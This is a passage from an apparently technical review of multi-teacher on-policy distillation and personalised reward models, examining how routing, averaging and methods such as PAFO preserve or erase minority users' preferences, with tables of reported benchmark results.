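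The reverse loss can also favour a response that no teacher ranks first. Suppose two teachers are weighted equally. The first gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 89%, 1% and 10%, and the second gives them 1%, 89% and 10%. A student trained with the forward loss gives A and B 45% each and C 10%. A student trained with the reverse loss gives A and B 33% each and C 35%, because one teacher almost rules out A and the other almost rules out B, while both give C 10%.

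### Sending each example to one teacher

The alternative to averaging is routing, in which each training example goes to a single teacher. Whether routing preserves disagreement depends on whether the student's input shows which teacher was used. If 70% of the copies of a prompt go to the first teacher and 30% to the second, and nothing in the input distinguishes them, the average loss over the copies is the same weighted sum as before, so the student again converges to 0.66 or 0.71.

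If the router chooses the teacher by the user's group and the student also receives that group as an input, the student can match both teachers with no remaining loss. Routing also works without a label when the prompt itself shows which teacher applies, as when one teacher supervises mathematics problems and another programming tasks. Nearly all the recent experiments use prompts that show this.

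They use multi-teacher on-policy distillation to train language models rather than reward models. In older forms of distillation, the student learns to copy responses written by the teacher, so it gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities at each token.

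Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, train copies of one fine-tuned language model by reinforcement learning, one copy per domain, and then distil these teachers back into the starting model. Their score is the share of each teacher's gain that a method recovers, averaged over the domains, with gains measured from the starting model rather than a pooled one. With teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, the distilled student scored 0.94. Joint reinforcement learning on all three domains scored 0.88, and a plain average of the teachers' weights scored 0.33. Adding the teachers' task vectors scored 0.86 but recovered only 73% of the gain in mathematics, while the distilled student recovered at least 91% in every domain.

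Developers have adopted the method quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it. The paper also notes that most versions still use the prompt's domain label to choose the teacher.

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared routing with averaging directly. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and three teachers, and changed only how the teachers shared the supervision. The table gives each student's benchmark scores and the share it closed of the gap between the starting model and the teachers.

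| | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | Average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.0 | 16.0 | 41.7 | 24.9 | 0% |
| All teachers on every prompt, equal weights | 20.1 | 18.7 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 54% |
| One teacher per prompt, chosen by label | 22.6 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 30.2 | 94% |
| The three teachers, each in its own domain | 22.5 | 21.3 | 47.7 | 30.5 | 100% |

Averaging lost almost half the gain even though the teachers hardly contradicted one another. Outside its own domain, no teacher scored more than 1.3 points below the starting model. On a mathematics problem, the instruction-following teacher therefore gives roughly the same target as the starting model would, and under equal weights the mathematics teacher supplies only a third of the combined target. Averaging would similarly dilute a minority specialist's contribution if the others had no preference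 on the question.

### Does disagreement hold the student back?

Even with perfect routing, training from each teacher changes the same weights, so the teachers could still interfere with one another. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open-MOPD* with three teachers (mathematics, code and instruction following) that all started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. That model averaged 25.7 on their benchmarks. Three separate students, each distilled from one teacher, averaged 31.6. A single student distilled from all three averaged only 28.1, and instruction following fell furthest behind.

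Disagreement was measured as the difference between the highest and lowest log-probability that the three teachers gave each token the student wrote. The difference was 0.126 on average, which corresponds to the most favourable teacher giving a token a probability about 13% higher than the least favourable one did. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1, which means the highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest. On instruction-following prompts, the share was 3.9%.

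They then removed the most contested tokens from the loss. The student's score fell by 0.52 points without the top 1%, 0.73 without the top 5% and 0.75 without the top 20%. It should have risen if conflict over these tokens had been harming the student. In another test, they kept the routed teacher on tokens where the difference exceeded 1 and used the average of the three teachers' log-probabilities everywhere else. The score fell by 0.83 points, so averaging did harm even where the teachers nearly agreed.

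Gao and colleagues conclude that disagreement, measured this way, is unlikely to be the main bottleneck. They found three others:

- Answers to mathematics and code problems averaged about 10,500 tokens, and answers to instruction-following prompts 409. Because every token counts equally in the loss, instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but 0.99% of the training signal.
- The student approached its teachers at different speeds. When the researchers gave each domain a third of the tokens, instruction following's share of the total update still fell from 49% to about 9% within 25 steps.
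- To save computation, developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. The later updates then rely on the student's old probabilities.

Correcting all three raised the student's score to 31.2 and its recovered share, relative to the three teachers, from 35.6% to 83.4%. Part of that gain came from changing the batch settings, which alone raised the uncorrected student's score to 29.3 and its recovered share to 54%. Weighting the domains equally by tokens added 1.2 points on its own, almost all in instruction following.

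The score drop in the masking test does not rule out interference. Masking a contested token removes any interference it causes, but also removes the routed teacher's advice where that advice is most distinctive. The score would still fall if the lost advice helped more than the interference hurt. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, show how much can depend on a few such tokens. With a single mathematics teacher, they trained a student only on the tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did. These were under 1.5% of the total, yet the student averaged 64.5 on mathematics benchmarks, against 64.1 when it learned from every token.

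Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* that mathematics and code teachers were compatible, but that adding either to a medical teacher lowered medical accuracy. Their 4-billion-parameter student began at 41.0% on medical questions and reached 47.9% with the medical teacher alone. When the mathematics teacher supervised the same student on mathematics problems, mathematics improved but medical accuracy ended at 39.5%, below where it started. In a test with all three teachers, Gao and colleagues' method for balancing the domains left medical accuracy at 38.8%, compared with 41.0% for ordinary routing.

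The cause may be the medical teacher's origin rather than its subject matter. It came from a different, larger model than the other two teachers, and Ma and colleagues found that training is stable only when teachers share the student's starting point. All the teachers in Gao and colleagues' experiment shared it. In both studies, though, each prompt showed which teacher applied, so the student's losses came from training or capacity, not missing information.

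Reward models would face these problems in a different form. Instruction following lost influence because its answers were short, but a reward model's loss has one term per comparison, however long the responses are. A group would therefore lose influence if it had few comparisons.

### Rules for contested tokens

Tian and colleagues' remedy, cross-teacher guarding, has the other teachers score the student's response too. For each token, it computes the log of the ratio between each teacher's probability and the starting model's. It strengthens the routed teacher's signal on that token if another teacher has moved in the same direction from the starting model, and weakens it if they have moved in opposite directions. A second step removes part of any update that would increase the other teacher's loss on the same response. Because two fully opposed teachers could cancel an update, the method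 always keeps a minimum fraction of the update's size.

Guarding raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points over ordinary routing, depending on the student's size and the other domain. With all three domains, the average rose from 49.8% to 52.9%. When medicine was paired with mathematics, either step alone brought medical accuracy to about 48%. To check whether disagreement predicts interference, Tian and colleagues also sorted batches of responses by how much the teachers disagreed and counted how often the two teachers' gradients conflicted. From the fifth of batches with the least disagreement to the fifth with the most, the conflict rate rose from 24% to 40% in mathematics and from 46% to 76% in medicine.

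Lin and colleagues' consensus distillation is stricter. It compares each teacher's probability for a token with the student's. If all the teachers' probabilities are higher, the student's rises, and if all are lower, it falls. If they are split, the student follows the routed teacher unless another teacher differs from the student in the opposite direction by more than a set limit, in which case the token has no effect. With a limit of 0.8 on the log scale (a ratio of about 2.2), the average score was 65.4 in mathematics and 58.3 in code, compared with 64.2 and 55.8 for ordinary routing. With a limit of zero, over 90% of tokens eventually had no effect, and the student did no better than with ordinary routing.

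Sun and colleagues' method, TrustMOPD, needs no labels. At each token, it measures how far each teacher's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, divides that distance by the teacher's usual movement, and gives most of the weight to the teacher with the highest result. The idea is that a specialist departs from the starting model mainly where it has learned something. The student closed 91.5% of the gap to its teachers, nearly matching the 94% for labelled routing. When most of the training prompts combined two skills, such as a mathematics problem with formatting instructions, it closed 98.0%, compared with 54.5% for the best alternative without labels.

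### What the same rules would do to a minority preference

A mathematics teacher and a code teacher rarely disagree about which answer to a problem is right. When they disagree about a token, one of them is usually outside its field, so discounting the disagreement does little harm. But specialists for two different groups can give opposite answers even when both are within their field.

Suppose the two teachers from the earlier example supervise a student that knows each user's group. The first group's teacher gives A a probability of 0.9, the second group's teacher gives it 0.1, and the student starts at 0.5. Each rule then gives the following probabilities of A.

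| Rule | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by group | 90% | 10% |
| Guarding, if it halves the contested signal | 75% | 25% |
| Consensus distillation, limit of 0.8 | 60% | 40% |
| TrustMOPD, if both teachers have moved equally far | 50% | 50% |

The guarding figure leaves out the second step. In consensus distillation, the student's probability of B for the first group falls from 50% to 40% and then stops, because the second teacher's 90% is by then more than 2.2 times the student's probability. TrustMOPD ignores the group label and takes a weighted average of the two teachers. At the setting Sun and colleagues used, a teacher that had moved 1.5 times as far as the other, relative to its usual movement, would receive 94% of the weight for both groups.

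Guarding and consensus distillation still rank the responses correctly for each group here, but with smaller margins. Under consensus distillation, the margin shrinks from 2.20 to 0.39. The ranking can be wrong if the student starts from a pooled model. If the student started at 80% for A and the limit were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the second group's updates would stop at 55% for A, and the student would still rank A first for people who prefer B.

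A majority vote among teachers would be harsher on minority views. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma et al., 2026) uses such a vote to choose a teacher for each token. Its teachers are copies of a single model that see different parts of a worked solution. In a preliminary test, the most helpful teacher belonged to the majority in 78% to 91% of cases. Teachers in the minority still improved accuracy by 1.9 points on average, compared with 3.3 for the majority. Excluding the minority is reasonable for solving mathematics problems. But if each teacher represented a group of people, the same vote would exclude the minority's teacher from every comparison on which the groups differ.

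Most published pipelines settle human disagreements before distillation begins, so the student rarely learns from teachers that disagree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes one teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Each type of task goes to only one teacher, so any disagreement among people about what is helpful has to be resolved in the second teacher before the student learns from it.

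In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed one teacher to favour a particular animal and a particular plant, had it write only numbers, and trained students on the output. The students picked up both preferences, but the one mentioned second in the teacher's instructions was weaker until the dataset grew large. Mixing data from both orders made the two preferences more even. Preferences can therefore compete during distillation even when they do not conflict, as with a favourite animal and a favourite plant.

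In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to plan in artificial environments with themes such as alchemy and livestock farming, and varied how much the teachers' ways of planning had in common. The student converged to what the teachers shared. When the teachers' patterns partly overlapped, it could learn from a new teacher without forgetting much, but when they conflicted completely, it overfitted to the new teacher and lost much of what it had learned before. The student should have been able to tell from the theme which environment it was in, so missing information is an unlikely explanation.

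## How much of a minority specialist survives in one distilled reward model?

PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to testing this directly. It trains separate reward models for people with common and rare preferences, then distils them into one student model that receives information about the user. On its two datasets, the student kept 29% and 37% of the minority specialist's advantage over a model trained on everyone, and lost no accuracy for the majority.

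### Two teachers and one student

Zhao and colleagues first train a user-conditioned reward model on all users' comparisons. Common preferences dominate this training, so the base model also serves as the majority's teacher. They then train it further on the minority's comparisons alone to produce the minority specialist, which is the second teacher. To distill both teachers into one student, they send each training comparison to the teacher for that user's group. The student also receives information about the user, so it does not have to average the two teachers.

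Let m_T be the teacher's margin in favour of the response the user chose, and m_S the student's margin. The distillation loss for that comparison is

loss = −σ(m_T) log σ(m_S) − (1 − σ(m_T)) log(1 − σ(m_S))

The slope of the distillation loss with respect to the student's margin, m_S, is σ(m_S) − σ(m_T), so the loss is lowest when m_S equals the teacher's margin, m_T. Training combines this loss with the ordinary one, −log σ(m_S), which always pushes m_S up. A coefficient sets the balance between the two losses.

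The data already show which response each user chose, so it is not obvious why a teacher should help. Suppose the student gives the chosen response a 60% probability. The ordinary loss then pulls the margin upwards with a strength of 0.40. With distillation, the strength is 0.35 if the teacher gives the response 95%, but only 0.05 if the teacher gives it 65%. Distillation therefore pulls less hard than the ordinary loss, but the difference is small where the teacher is confident. A specialist trained only on the minority's comparisons is likely to be confident about them, which would give the minority a larger share of the total update. If so, PAFO works partly by reweighting individual comparisons.

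### The simulated users

Both experiments use simulated people and the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The first uses the dataset from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024), in which each user is a weighted combination of ten reward models. The dataset has about 10,400 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from leading language models. Zhao and colleagues created 100 users, with 20 training and 20 test comparisons each. Every comparison pairs the response the user scores highest with the one they score lowest.

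A concentration parameter controls how evenly the weights are spread. Zollo and colleagues observed that at 0.01, users cluster tightly around the ten original reward models. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.001 to make preferences more polarised, so their 100 users are close to copies of the ten models. A user's support rate in this dataset is the average share of other users who would make the same choices, and the 15 users with the lowest rates form the minority.

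The second dataset, DSP, comes from *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023). Cheng, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions in the style of an expert in academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art, and kept an existing plain answer to each question as a fifth style. Zhao and colleagues created 500 users who each always prefer one style: 60% academic, 25% business, and 5% for each of the three minority styles (entertainment, literature and plain answers). Each comparison sets the user's favourite style against one of the other four, picked at random. The support rate is the share of users with the same favourite.

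### What the student kept

The table shows accuracy on the test comparisons. Reweighting counts the minority's comparisons more heavily, and regularisation penalises differences between users' rewards. Both methods build on the design of the base model, P-RLHF.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no conditioning | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
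| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (base model) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Regularisation | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

With the base model as the pooled model, the recovered shares are

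PersonalLLM: (75.00 − 70.33) / (86.67 − 70.33) = 29%
DSP: (74.47 − 69.67) / (82.73 − 69.67) = 37%

The first figure is based on only 300 test comparisons for the PersonalLLM minority. The base model got 211 right, PAFO 225 and the specialist 260. PAFO therefore recovered 14 of the specialist's 49 extra correct answers, and a good part of that gain could be due to chance. On DSP, which has 1,500 comparisons, PAFO recovered 72 of the specialist's 196 extra correct answers, which is firmer evidence. The results include no measure of how much accuracy varies between training runs.

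For a question about what a successful job hunt requires, for example, one DSP user who prefers the literary style chose an answer in rhyming verse over a researcher's numbered list. The base model's margin for the verse was −3.77, which gives it a 2% chance of being chosen. PAFO's margin was +0.66, or a 66% chance. Zhao and colleagues chose this example to show the method at its best, and PAFO's prediction is still far from certain.

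Training on the minority's comparisons alone made the specialist more accurate for the minority, but it lowered majority accuracy by 15 points on PersonalLLM and 29 points on DSP, even though the specialist still received information about the user. Zhao and colleagues say that PAFO was meant to deliver as much of the specialist's benefit as possible without lowering majority accuracy, not to match the specialist.

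A developer who knows each user's group could keep both models, using the specialist for the minority and the base model for the majority. Compared with PAFO, this would raise overall accuracy by only 0.25 points on PersonalLLM and one point on DSP, but it would raise minority accuracy by 12 and 8 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAFO, because choosing the right model for each user requires a group label that PAFO's student model doesn't have. Some of the gap may therefore come from the missing label rather than from a failure to learn from the teachers.

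### Most of the improvement comes from knowing the user

PAFO raised minority accuracy on DSP by 43.0 points over the unconditioned Bradley-Terry model, but 38.2 of those points came from its base model, P-RLHF, before any distillation. P-RLHF comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) and adds a learned representation of the user to the language model's input. On PersonalLLM, it accounts for 13.7 of the 18.3 points gained. If we took the unconditioned model as the pooled one, PAFO would recover 61% of the specialist's advantage on PersonalLLM and 84% on DSP, but P-RLHF alone would already recover 46% and 75%. The lower figures of 29% and 37% measure what distillation added, because they use P-RLHF as the pooled model.

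The way DSP was built explains why VPL, GPO and the unconditioned model all scored only 31% to 34% for the minority. Each user's favourite style is compared equally often with each of the other four. Suppose a model ranks the styles in the same order for everyone, with academic first, business second and the three rare styles below them. It would be right half the time for users whose favourite it ranks third, a quarter of the time for those whose favourite it ranks fourth, and never for those whose favourite it ranks fifth, an average of 25%. The actual scores are close to this, as if VPL and GPO had learned one ranking for all users.

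The same ranking would be right for 93% of the majority's comparisons, since it would always satisfy users who prefer academic answers and satisfy business users three-quarters of the time. Every method in the table scored below 80%. The models must therefore often have failed to recognise the styles, a problem unrelated to conflict between users. Some of the minority's errors presumably have the same cause.

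Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a likely reason for VPL's result. VPL compresses a user's past choices into a short code, but during training the rest of the model can come to ignore that code. They tested this by reversing all of a user's choices. The reversal flipped the sign of the average code when training had gone well but barely changed it when training had failed, so the failed model could not distinguish the user from someone with opposite tastes. The failure appeared on datasets with varied prompts and several types of user, although the same method had separated the users of a simpler dataset.

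An earlier independent experiment supports the ordering of these methods. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated eight users from PersonalLLM's reward models, with far more data per user than Zhao and colleagues had. One user agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of comparisons. A pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, a separate model for each user preserved them, and the P-RLHF design preserved them only in part. Dong and colleagues also judged that VPL and GPO did not protect minority users. More data per user therefore does not seem enough to close the gap between a conditioned model and a specialist.

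### Does distillation do better than simpler training?

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of PAFO were necessary. In one variant, they distilled the base model into the minority specialist without sending the minority's comparisons to a separate teacher. In another, they replaced margin matching with further supervised fine-tuning. For each variant, the table gives the minority's recovered share and the change in majority accuracy from the base model.

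| Variant | PersonalLLM, recovered | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, recovered | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority teacher only | 6% | +1.0 points | −1% | +0.5 points |
| Fine-tuning instead of margins | 20% | +0.2 points | −17% | −0.6 points |
| Reweighting | 18% | +0.8 points | 23% | −2.0 points |
| PAFO | 29% | +1.8 points | 37% | +0.3 points |

The first row shows that further training can easily erase a specialist's gains. This variant began with the specialist's high minority accuracy, but learning from the majority's teacher lowered it almost to the base model's level. In the second row, fine-tuning left the minority worse off than before on DSP, but on PersonalLLM the fine-tuned model got 221 of the minority's 300 comparisons right, only four fewer than PAFO. The evidence for matching margins therefore comes mainly from DSP.

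PAFO's lead over reweighting is also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With 15% of users in the minority, its comparisons would need a weight of about 5.7 to match the majority's in total. Even the small weights recovered 18% and 23% of the specialist's advantage. On DSP they also lowered the majority's score by two points, and larger weights might have lowered it further.

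Zhao and colleagues describe PAFO as the only method that substantially improves accuracy for the minority without reducing it for the majority. That holds on DSP, but on PersonalLLM reweighting also improved accuracy over the base model for both groups, by 3.0 points for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. Regularisation improved both by smaller amounts.

PAFO beat the base model for both groups whether the minority was defined as 10%, 15% or 20% of users. The results depended more on the balance between the two losses. As the weight on the ordinary loss increased, minority accuracy rose and then fell, while majority accuracy hardly changed.

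### Accuracy still depends on how common a preference is

Zhao and colleagues measured how much a model favours common preferences by fitting a straight line to its accuracy for each user against that user's support rate. A slope of zero would mean that the popularity of a user's preferences made no difference to accuracy.

| Method | Slope on PersonalLLM | Slope on DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no conditioning | 0.77 | 0.68 |
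| VPL | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPO | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| P-RLHF | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Regularisation | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| PAFO | 0.42 | 0.17 |

On DSP, the line for the unconditioned model predicts 37 points more accuracy for a style that 60% of users prefer than for one that 5% prefer. P-RLHF, which conditions on the user, reduces this difference to 13 points, and PAFO reduces it to 9. Reweighting matches PAFO on this measure, partly because it lowers accuracy for the majority. On PersonalLLM, PAFO is still about 4 points more accurate, on average, for a user with 10 points more support.

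Zhao and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean. On DSP it fell from 0.151 for the base model to 0.131 for PAFO. Each user had only 20 test comparisons, so chance alone would produce a value of about 0.12 even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. Most of the remaining variation between DSP users is therefore probably noise in the test, and the slope is more informative.

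### Does the theory guarantee an improvement for both groups?

PAFO is meant to produce a Pareto improvement, which helps at least one group without harming any other. Zhao and colleagues support this aim with a theorem that compares the distillation update with an ideal update, which mixes the groups' gradients so that every group benefits.

The argument begins with the strength of the teacher's pull relative to that of the ordinary loss:

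c = (σ(m_T) − σ(m_S)) / (1 − σ(m_S))

If the teacher gives the chosen response 90%, c is 0.5 when the student gives it 80% and 0.8 when the student gives it 50%. A group that the student serves badly therefore tends to receive more weight, and this weight shrinks as the student catches up with the teacher. Within each group, the distillation update equals the average c times the group's own gradient, plus an error term that arises because c and the gradient can vary together. The theorem then states that

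cos(distillation update, ideal update) ≥ (μ − ν) / (1 + ν)

Here μ is the cosine between the ideal update and the distillation update without its error term, and ν is the size of the error relative to that error-free update. The theorem guarantees that μ is positive as long as some change could still benefit every group, but it sets no limit on ν. If μ were 0.3 and ν were 0.5, the bound would be −0.13, which would not rule out an update pointing away from the ideal one.

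A positive cosine does not guarantee a Pareto improvement either. Suppose two groups' gradients are equally long, with a cosine of −0.8 between them, and the error term is zero. If the average c is 0.5 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the cosine between the distillation update and the ideal one is 0.45. But the update makes the model worse for the minority, because the majority's gradient outweighs the minority's, as can also happen in pooled training. Such a large difference in c may be rare in practice, since c grows when a group falls behind. Zhao and colleagues argue that this tendency will keep PAFO close to the ideal direction, but they do not prove that it is strong enough.

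The proof also assumes that the teacher is never less confident than the student in the response the user chose. If the teacher gives that response 70% and the student gives it 80%, c is −0.5, and distillation pushes the student away from the chosen response. On PersonalLLM, PAFO got 30 more of the majority's test comparisons right than the base model that taught it, so it was more confident than its teacher in the chosen response on at least 30 of them. The assumption concerns training comparisons, so these test results do not refute it, but they make it doubtful that the assumption holds throughout training. The evidence that both groups benefit comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

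### What the developer has to know

Even without a group label, the finished student needs some information about the user. PAFO's prompt format includes a learned user representation and two earlier questions with answers the user liked. On DSP, a single liked answer may be enough to reveal the user's favourite style. Accuracy rose as Zhao and colleagues added examples, and the first helped much more than the second.

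All the test comparisons come from users who also supplied training data, so the results do not show how well PAFO would serve new users. Dong and colleagues point out that the P-RLHF design has no built-in way to handle new users with little data. PAFO could still use a new user's liked answers, but it would have no learned representation of that user.

During training, the developer also has to know who belongs to the minority. For PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues calculated support rates by applying every simulated user's scoring function to every other user's comparisons. This is impossible with real annotators, who have no scoring function and usually judge different responses. A developer would have to estimate the groups first, and mistakes would send comparisons to the wrong teacher.

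Simulated users also never contradict themselves or change their minds, and Zhao and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation and the assumption of stable preferences among PAFO's limitations. Human judgements of personalised answers are much harder to predict. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of such answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings (1 is perfect agreement), and trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. Those models predicted overall ratings rather than each user's own, so the result does not show how PAFO would perform, but it suggests that accuracies of 75% to 90% depend heavily on the users being simulated.

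### Rival methods

No independent group appears to have repeated the PAFO experiment. The closest follow-up, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), shares two authors with PAFO. Its method, P-TTT, temporarily changes a few of the reward model's weights for each user, based on the responses that user has chosen and rejected. On another dataset built from PersonalLLM, P-TTT was right 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for VPL and GPO. The experiment did not include PAFO or P-RLHF, and the paper reports no separate results for minority users.

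An unconditioned model was also right only about 50% of the time in that experiment, compared with 83% in the version of PersonalLLM that Zhao and colleagues used for PAFO. Users evidently disagree much less in the PAFO version, perhaps because its comparisons pair each user's favourite response with their least favourite. A response ranked last of eight by one reward model is often ranked low by the others too. PAFO's results on PersonalLLM are therefore weaker evidence about conflicting preferences than its results on DSP, where users who favour different styles always disagree on comparisons between those two styles.

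Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models understand the user histories in their prompts. In models that had learned to use a list of the user's past comparisons, they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the list described a person with the opposite tastes. Even so, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models were still using the histories, perhaps to recognise which user was asking, since including them had raised accuracy on the training data from about 48% to 97% in one case. PAFO's prompts list only liked answers, so they have no such labels to misread, but a similar test could replace those answers with ones in another style and check whether the ranking changed.

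*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shared model and lets each user adapt it, whereas PAFO trains specialists and merges them at the end. The shared model comes from federated learning, in which users train copies on their own data and a server averages the copies' weights. The 40 simulated users fell into four groups, preferring either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones. When the groups were equally large, the shared model was right only 50% of the time. After ten more training steps on each user's own data, average accuracy reached 93%, slightly above that of models trained separately for each group.

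Kim and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between a reward model learning to recognise a quality, such as humour, and learning whether to favour it. All users need the model to recognise the quality, so averaging preserves that ability. Their opposing preferences cancel out, so the shared model has no net preference and is easy to shift in either direction.

When two groups had 15 members each and the other two had five, the shared model instead strongly favored the majority. Its average margin on the test comparisons it got wrong was −27, and after ten steps of individual training, average accuracy was 62%. Drawing users equally from all four groups during the shared training reduced that margin to −3.7, and ten steps then raised accuracy to 92%. Doubling the length of the shared training without balancing the groups brought accuracy to 91%, so imbalance mainly slowed learning. PAFO's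 base model also learns from unbalanced data, and these results suggest that its minority specialist might do better if it started from a balanced model. However, this approach requires a separate set of adapted weights for every user, and each simulated user had about 1,200 comparisons to train on, rather than PAFO's 20.

The method also addresses PAFO's need to know the groups in advance. It trains several provisional models, repeatedly assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, and uses the resulting clusters to balance training. With four models, it recovered the four simulated groups exactly. With two or three, accuracy after ten steps was still 91% to 93%, so the clusters did not have to be exact.

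*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead trains a single reward model under fairness constraints. These constraints concern demographic groups, whereas PAFO defines its minority as people with rare preferences, who don't necessarily share any demographic trait.

Of these methods, only the federated one has been tested on real annotators' disagreements. Kim and colleagues used 34 people's judgements of Reddit summaries. After 240 steps of individual training, balanced sampling gave an average accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary federated learning and 61.0% for a model that began with pooled training. With two larger language models, balanced sampling's lead over ordinary federated learning was 1.8 and 0.9 points. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation in accuracy between annotators, which was about seven points. Dong and colleagues also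 found that the majority vote matched each of the dataset's five most active annotators on 81% to 87% of comparisons, so modelling annotators separately may add little accuracy on this dataset.

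## Which preferences are lost first?

A shared reward model is more likely to lose a preference if few people hold it, people hold it only weakly, it depends on context, or it contradicts what most people want. These properties often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. In the PAFO experiment, for example, accuracy was lower for users with uncommon preferences, but those preferences also directly contradicted the majority's.

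### Weak preferences

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured what reward models learn from individual comparisons. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different subsets of users from PRISM, and did the same with a second dataset, Community, which contains about 137,000 comparisons from 770 people. Each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. Its memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on it gave to the user's choice, minus the average for models that weren't. A comparison with averages of 90% and 60% would score 0.30.

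PRISM's participants also rated the responses, so the gap between two ratings shows how strongly a person preferred one of them. The stronger the preference, the better the models fitted comparisons they had trained on. On unseen comparisons, which came from other users, the strength of the preference made almost no difference unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues think a model should do the opposite, handling obvious cases with general rules and saving memorisation for close or controversial ones.

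Part of the PRISM result follows from the experiment's design, because the training loss depended on the size of the rating gap. The same pattern in Community is more informative, because the loss there did not use the gap directly. But the researchers estimated the Community gap from different users' ratings of the same responses, so it may partly measure how widely people share a preference. All the scores are for finished models, so they do not show whether models learn strong preferences earlier in training than weak ones.

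### Reversed labels

A reward model's accuracy can stay almost constant while its margins shrink. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons, then tested the reward models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. With 30% of the training labels reversed, a small model (DeBERTa, 86 million parameters) was still right more than 61% of the time, but its average margin had already halved with 16% reversed. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved with 33% reversed.

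The arithmetic of the pooled loss explains most of this. If a share p of people choose A and a random share s of the labels is reversed, A's share in the data becomes

p′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2s)(p − 1/2)

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.3, A's share falls to 62% and the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The margin halves at s = 0.22, but it stays positive and the ranking stays the same until half of the labels are reversed. In practice accuracy falls sooner, because a model trained on limited data can easily get the sign of a small margin wrong.

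Accuracy also hides changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it ranked the responses differently in 11% of test comparisons. About 6% must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

### How a dissenting bloc disappears from the average

Suppose the reversed labels came instead from a bloc of 30% of people who always want the opposite of what everyone else wants. If its members judge randomly chosen comparisons, their labels look the same as random error in anonymous data, so pooled training gives the same model. A model with 61% accuracy on the original labels would be right 61% of the time for everybody if the reversed labels were errors, but only 39% of the time for the bloc if they were its real preferences.

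A developer who tests the model only on the majority's labels would see 61% in both cases. Including the bloc's labels in the test would lower the figure to 54%, but noisy labels would lower it too. A bloc that disagrees only on some subjects is even harder to notice. If it makes up 10% of people and dissents on a fifth of comparisons, its dissenting labels are 2% of the test data. A model that got all of them wrong would lose two points of accuracy overall and 20 points on the bloc's labels.

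Random reversal poorly models dissent concentrated in this way. A religious minority might supply 10% of all comparisons but 60% of those about its religion, and a pooled model could then learn the minority's preferences on that subject. Random reversal spreads the contradictions evenly, so no subject has a dissenting majority. Unlike real dissent that is consistent, it also contains no preference that conditioning could recover.

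Wu also tested reversing only certain training comparisons. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins almost eliminated the average margin and changed 40% of the small model's rankings, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23%. The same amount of dissent can therefore change many more rankings when it falls on close cases. This qualifies the finding on memorisation, because models may fit weak preferences less closely and still depend on them to rank new responses.

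### Confident scores where people split

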